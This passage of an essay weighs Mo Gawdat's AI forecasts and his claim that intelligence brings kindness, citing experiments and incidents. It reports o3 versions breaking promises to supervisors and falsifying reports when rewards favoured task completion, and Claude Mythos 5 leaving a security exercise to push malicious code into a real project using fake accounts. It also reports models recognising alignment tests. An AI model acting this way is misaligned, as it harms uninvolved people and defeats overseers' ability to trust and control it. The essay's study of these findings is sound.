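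His AGI forecast depends on how AGI is defined. In 2025 he said AGI would be better than humans at everything, "including being a CEO". No system meets that standard. He had earlier predicted 2027 and brought the date forward to "2026, latest". In Barcelona he told people not to wait for AGI and said that constant talk of it mainly helps companies justify their valuations. He added that for most purposes AI only has to beat the average colleague, and that it already does.

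The vague forecasts may still be right. AI has changed a great deal since 2023, but a sympathetic listener and a sceptic could disagree about whether it has redefined the world, and the forecast gives no way to settle the argument. Gawdat could have made the Barcelona forecast testable by predicting, for instance, that American unemployment would pass 15% by December 2027.

Gawdat deserves credit for the general direction of his warnings. He published a popular book about the dangers of AI more than a year before ChatGPT, at a time when he says the media didn't want to discuss them. He was also right when he said in Barcelona that AI was producing results in mathematics, science and code that most of the public had not yet noticed.

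### Jobs and timelines in 2026

There is some evidence that AI is hurting young workers, but little sign so far of the mass unemployment Gawdat expects. *No Widespread Displacement...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

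The two studies cover different countries and don't measure exactly the same thing, so both could be right. The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every young person who can't find work, since a weak economy can also make employers stop hiring beginners. Gawdat conceded in Barcelona that jobs were not disappearing as fast as the headlines suggested. He said the people losing them were mainly call-centre workers, and that several companies had brought humans back after losing money and customers. He puts this down to a delay of about a year before the public gets tools as good as those insiders already use.

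Forecasters disagree widely about how soon AI will surpass human experts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047.

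The institute's panel gave the later date for what looks like the easier standard, so different definitions can't explain this gap. Timing may explain part of it, since the panel answered in April and May, before months of rapid progress. Either way, Gawdat was wrong to tell Walker there was a "consensus" on 2029.

Gawdat's view of 2027 now has some serious support as a forecast of what AI will be able to do, but much less as a forecast of how the world will look, because companies, schools and governments take time to change. According to *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI* (Kemelova, 2026), Gawdat said at a press conference in Baku that the main obstacle to a world of abundance was institutional and cultural rather than technological. He was explaining why the benefits might arrive slowly, but slow institutions could also delay much of the disruption.

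### Expertise and certainty

Gawdat's lack of research experience is an obvious objection to him as a forecaster. He replies that he was "a very serious computer programmer" who wrote code into his fifties, and that a large part of Google's AI and robotics work was at Google X. This gives him more technical background than most commentators, but some of his technical claims are inconsistent with each other. In 2023 he told Bartlett that systems like ChatGPT would not come up with anything that hadn't been there before. Moments later he said that creativity means finding solutions nobody has tried, and that ChatGPT could do this with a prompt.

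In 2025, when Gawdat dismissed the idea of new jobs, Bartlett asked how he could be so sure. "I am not sure about anything," Gawdat replied, and said it would be arrogant to assume that he knew. Asked whether this was just another technology panic, like the fears about the tractor, he said, "It could be. I'm begging that I'm wrong." On Digital Disruption, he said that by "inevitable" he meant only that he was strongly convinced.

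These disclaimers are probably sincere, but Gawdat also uses phrases like "I can guarantee" and "there's absolutely no doubt", so a listener can't tell how confident he is. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% is uncertain too, but readers can see how uncertain, and they can judge a forecaster by a long series of such estimates. Gawdat rarely gives probabilities, and one of the few he has given is the zero for a disaster caused by AI itself.

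Gawdat compares himself to a doctor who has seen something worrying on an X-ray and has a duty to tell the patient. The comparison explains why he speaks out, but a doctor can check earlier readings against what happened to the patients. Gawdat himself says his earlier predictions in *Scary Smart* were "shockingly accurate".

He also advises people to ask what a speaker stands to gain, and uses this test against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The test also applies to Gawdat, who sells books about AI and runs an AI company that he says is worth $100 million, though he says he isn't building it for the money.

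## Gawdat's hope: raising AI to be kind

Gawdat expects AI to rescue people from the hardship he forecasts, for two reasons. He believes that AI learns values from how people behave, as a child does, so ordinary users can improve it by being decent online and towards machines. He also believes that greater intelligence brings greater respect for life, so a superintelligence would not choose to harm people and might govern them better than they govern themselves.

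These claims are in some tension, because if intelligence alone makes a mind kind, AI doesn't need a good upbringing. Gawdat can reconcile them by saying that upbringing matters in the early years, when AI is clever enough to do damage but not yet wise enough to refuse. His happy ending then depends almost entirely on the claim about intelligence.

### The yellow ball

Gawdat traces the comparison with children to a room of robot arms at Google X, one floor below his office. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he says each arm reached into a basket of children's toys, failed to pick anything up, and showed its gripper to a camera. One Friday after lunch, he saw an arm pick up a soft yellow ball. He told AI Magazine (2023) that it reminded him of his son Ali fitting his first puzzle piece, though he also joked that Google had spent millions of dollars to lift one ball.

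Gawdat said all the arms could do it the next day, and two days later they could pick up anything. "They are children. But very, very fast children," he told the NZ Herald. He reasoned that, like children, they were watching people, who set a bad example.

The story is good evidence that machines can learn quickly. Google researchers described a similar project in 2016, in which up to 14 arms made about 800,000 attempts over two months and all the attempts trained one neural network. If Gawdat saw that project, the shared network explains the overnight spread. Unlike children, the arms could all use an improvement learned from one arm's attempts.

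The story is much weaker evidence that machines learn values by watching people. In the NZ Herald's version, the arm showed the ball "proudly", but by Gawdat's own account the arms also showed the camera their failures. Engineers had also chosen the goal. The arms learned how to grasp, but the exercise could not have taught them whether they should grasp a particular thing. AI Magazine reports that Gawdat also saw the arms' self-teaching as an expression of sentience, which doesn't follow either.

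### What Gawdat asks people to do

In *Scary Smart*, Gawdat compares AI to the infant Superman, who has enormous powers and becomes a hero because the Kents raise him well, but might have become a villain in another family. Gawdat therefore asks readers to act like good parents. He wants them to be polite to chatbots and voice assistants, stop rewarding cruelty online, and behave in public as they would want a child to behave.

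The lessons come from his work on happiness. He argues that people everywhere agree on only three things: they want to be happy, they want those they care about to be happy, and they want to love and be loved. The method also resembles One Billion Happy, since both rely on small acts by very many people. In *Solve for Happy*, he argues that much unhappiness comes from seeing events wrongly. This may make the claim about intelligence seem natural to him, since a mind that saw more clearly might well be calmer and kinder.

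The three shared values are a reasonable starting point, but they don't settle what an AI should do when making one person happy would make another unhappy. For example, a landlord and a tenant can both want to be happy and still disagree about the rent.

### Where a user's behaviour could count

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then train it on selected examples of good answers, and often on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

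Once the model is released, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed. Thanking a chatbot may affect the rest of the conversation, but it won't change the model unless the company later trains on that conversation. Users can therefore influence training through public writing that a developer collects, saved conversations, or ratings of answers.

One person's share of the training text is tiny. Someone who published 1,000 words a day for ten years would produce about five million tokens. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained each of their models in *Alignment Pretraining* on about 550 billion tokens before the later stages of training, so this writer would supply about one part in 110,000. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which would cut the share to one part in three million. Most people write far less, and developers discard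 much of the text they collect.

Ratings can have more influence because companies use them to decide which behaviour to encourage. But people don't always reward what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users could have this effect without being rude to the model, just by approving of answers that agreed with them.

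### Experiments with text about AI

Tice and colleagues provide the best experimental support for part of Gawdat's idea. They compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added to the ordinary text invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

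The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, was always useful for a wide range of goals. They wrote the invented documents to match the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks, so that they could check whether any effect would carry over.

| Text used in training | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
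|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Much of the benefit survived further training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one whose training text included examples of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of the initial training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The added examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

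These results support Gawdat's view that examples matter, and adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. But the examples showed AIs behaving well, while Gawdat asks people to behave well. The experiment didn't test whether a model improves when people are kinder to each other on social media, or when they say "please" to it.

The researchers also used other language models to generate their documents. They added about 500 million tokens of these in that last 1%, which is as much as a hundred of the productive writers described above would publish in ten years. A company can produce the same amount without waiting for the public to become kinder.

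The results are also awkward for Gawdat, because his warnings about AI are part of the discussion that the researchers filtered out, and the filtered model behaved better than the one trained on that discussion. He need not stop warning people, since adding more stories of bad AI had only a modest effect on the article scenarios and none on the textbook ones. After the later training, the model trained on those added stories even did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

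The main weakness is that the models only had to pick one of two written answers. Choosing the right answer is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues also didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on for reasoning and coding.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can teach something nobody intended. A child who gets a sweet for every tidy room may learn to value tidiness, or to push everything under the bed before a parent looks in. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two outcomes apart in AI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

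An honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

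They ran this test on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

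Another part of the study is more relevant to Gawdat's advice because it tested conflicts between the preferences of the grader and those of ordinary users. In some documents, users preferred one style of code and the grader preferred another. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more strongly than earlier ones did, although the trend was weak or uncertain on some of the tasks.

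The results come from unfinished versions of one model, so they don't show how often released products behave like this. They also don't contradict Tice and colleagues, who studied an earlier stage of training. Good examples could give a model a good start, but it's still an open question whether a badly designed reward would then undo some of the benefit. The 9% figure is encouraging in one way, since it suggests that rewarding honesty can produce honest behaviour, at least while the model expects to be graded.

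If AI has parents, they are mostly the people who choose its training text and design its rewards. Users have some influence because, as customers and voters, they can press companies to do this well. That is probably a better use of their effort than being polite to a chatbot, though politeness may still be a good habit for its own sake.

### *Alive*

Gawdat seems to have moved some way towards this view. The publisher's description of his book *Alive* emphasises the values of those who wield AI's power rather than AI itself. Those people include ordinary users as well as executives, generals and ministers, whose choices matter far more.

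He wrote the book with Trixie, a character he made from several AI platforms, who gives her own perspective on the issues. This is an interesting way to show readers what AI can do, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is kind, because companies train chatbots to be pleasant to work with and Gawdat designed the character himself.

*Alive*, subtitled *A Human's Guide to Living in the World of AI*, is partly a survival guide to the coming changes. According to the Australian bookseller Booktopia, Gawdat builds on *Scary Smart*, describes a far future of "harmony and utopia", and suggests how people can help bring it about. Even if readers follow all his suggestions, that future still depends on how a superintelligence would treat them.

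### Does intelligence bring kindness?

Gawdat's main argument is that intelligent beings reach their goals with as little energy and destruction as possible, and that war and environmental damage are enormously wasteful. In interviews he imagines a general ordering an AI to kill a million people. The AI finds the order stupid, because it could settle the dispute with the enemy's AI in a microsecond. In 2025 he told Bartlett that the way to a better world was to replace the evil people at the top with AI.

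The example of the two AIs contains a good point. Wars usually leave both sides worse off than a settlement would, and machines that could exchange reliable information might find a settlement sooner. But a settlement protects only those who have something to bargain with, so two AIs could make peace by agreeing to divide up land that people were living on.

The wider argument about waste has a gap, because what counts as waste depends on the goal. Someone who wants timber sees an uncut forest as wasted wood, while someone who wants wildlife thinks cutting it down is the waste. More intelligence would help either of them succeed, but it wouldn't make them agree on what is wasteful.

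In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could, for example, have calculating more digits of pi as its only final goal. It would understand that people don't want to be turned into computer parts, but that knowledge would matter to it only if it affected the calculation.

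The thesis is about what is possible. It doesn't imply that a superintelligence would probably be hostile, and an AI trained on human writing may well have more humane goals than a random one. But the thesis does mean that Gawdat needs a further argument to conclude that a very intelligent AI would be kind.

Moral realists can offer one. They hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks, much as seven is prime. A better reasoner should discover more of these truths, just as it would discover more mathematics. Many realists add that a fully rational being who sees that an act is wrong will have some motivation not to do it. On this view, a superintelligence devoted to pi would be mistaken about what is worth doing and should eventually notice.

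Derek Parfit made this more plausible by imagining a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. However well he plans for this preference, it still seems irrational, which suggests that we can use reason to criticise goals as well as to pursue them. History also gives the realists some support, since arguments helped persuade many people that slavery was wrong.

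Bostrom answers that his thesis is compatible with moral realism. A being that ignores moral truth may not be fully rational, but it could still be extremely good at planning, which is what would make it dangerous. The realist argument is weakest in moving from knowing what is right to caring about it, since some people can explain exactly why a fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

Even a superintelligence that cared about moral truth might not give Gawdat the future he wants, because the truth might not favour humans. The AI might conclude that animals matter much more than people have assumed, or that the planet's resources should go to beings who can enjoy them more.

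Gawdat's hope for better government has a similar problem. An AI might well predict the effects of a tax better than a minister could, but people also disagree about how much growth to give up for equality, and superior intelligence doesn't obviously settle that. Citizens also might not be able to remove a superintelligence the way they can vote out a minister.

### A capable model that attacked a real project

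There is now some evidence on whether a capable model that can recognise harm will avoid it, though no superintelligence exists to test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network with internet access switched on. The model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

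In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation. As they added more information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, the model more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone. It still attacked in every sample. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect than the information about harm, reducing attacks to three runs out of 25.

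This is a problem for the idea that understanding harm is enough to prevent it. A moral realist could reply that a better reasoner might have stopped, since Mythos 5 often persuaded itself on poor grounds that its target was part of the simulation. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave such invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so greater general ability had not fixed this fault. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, though their evidence for this is only indirect.

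The experiments covered only security exercises, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They don't show that Mythos 5 wished anyone harm, or that a superintelligence would behave the same way.

Newer Anthropic models did much better in a wider set of simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra usually reasoned that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Gawdat could cite the Anthropic results, but not the OpenAI ones, as a sign that models grow kinder as they improve.

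The improvement at Anthropic is also hard to interpret. The newer models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognising tests.
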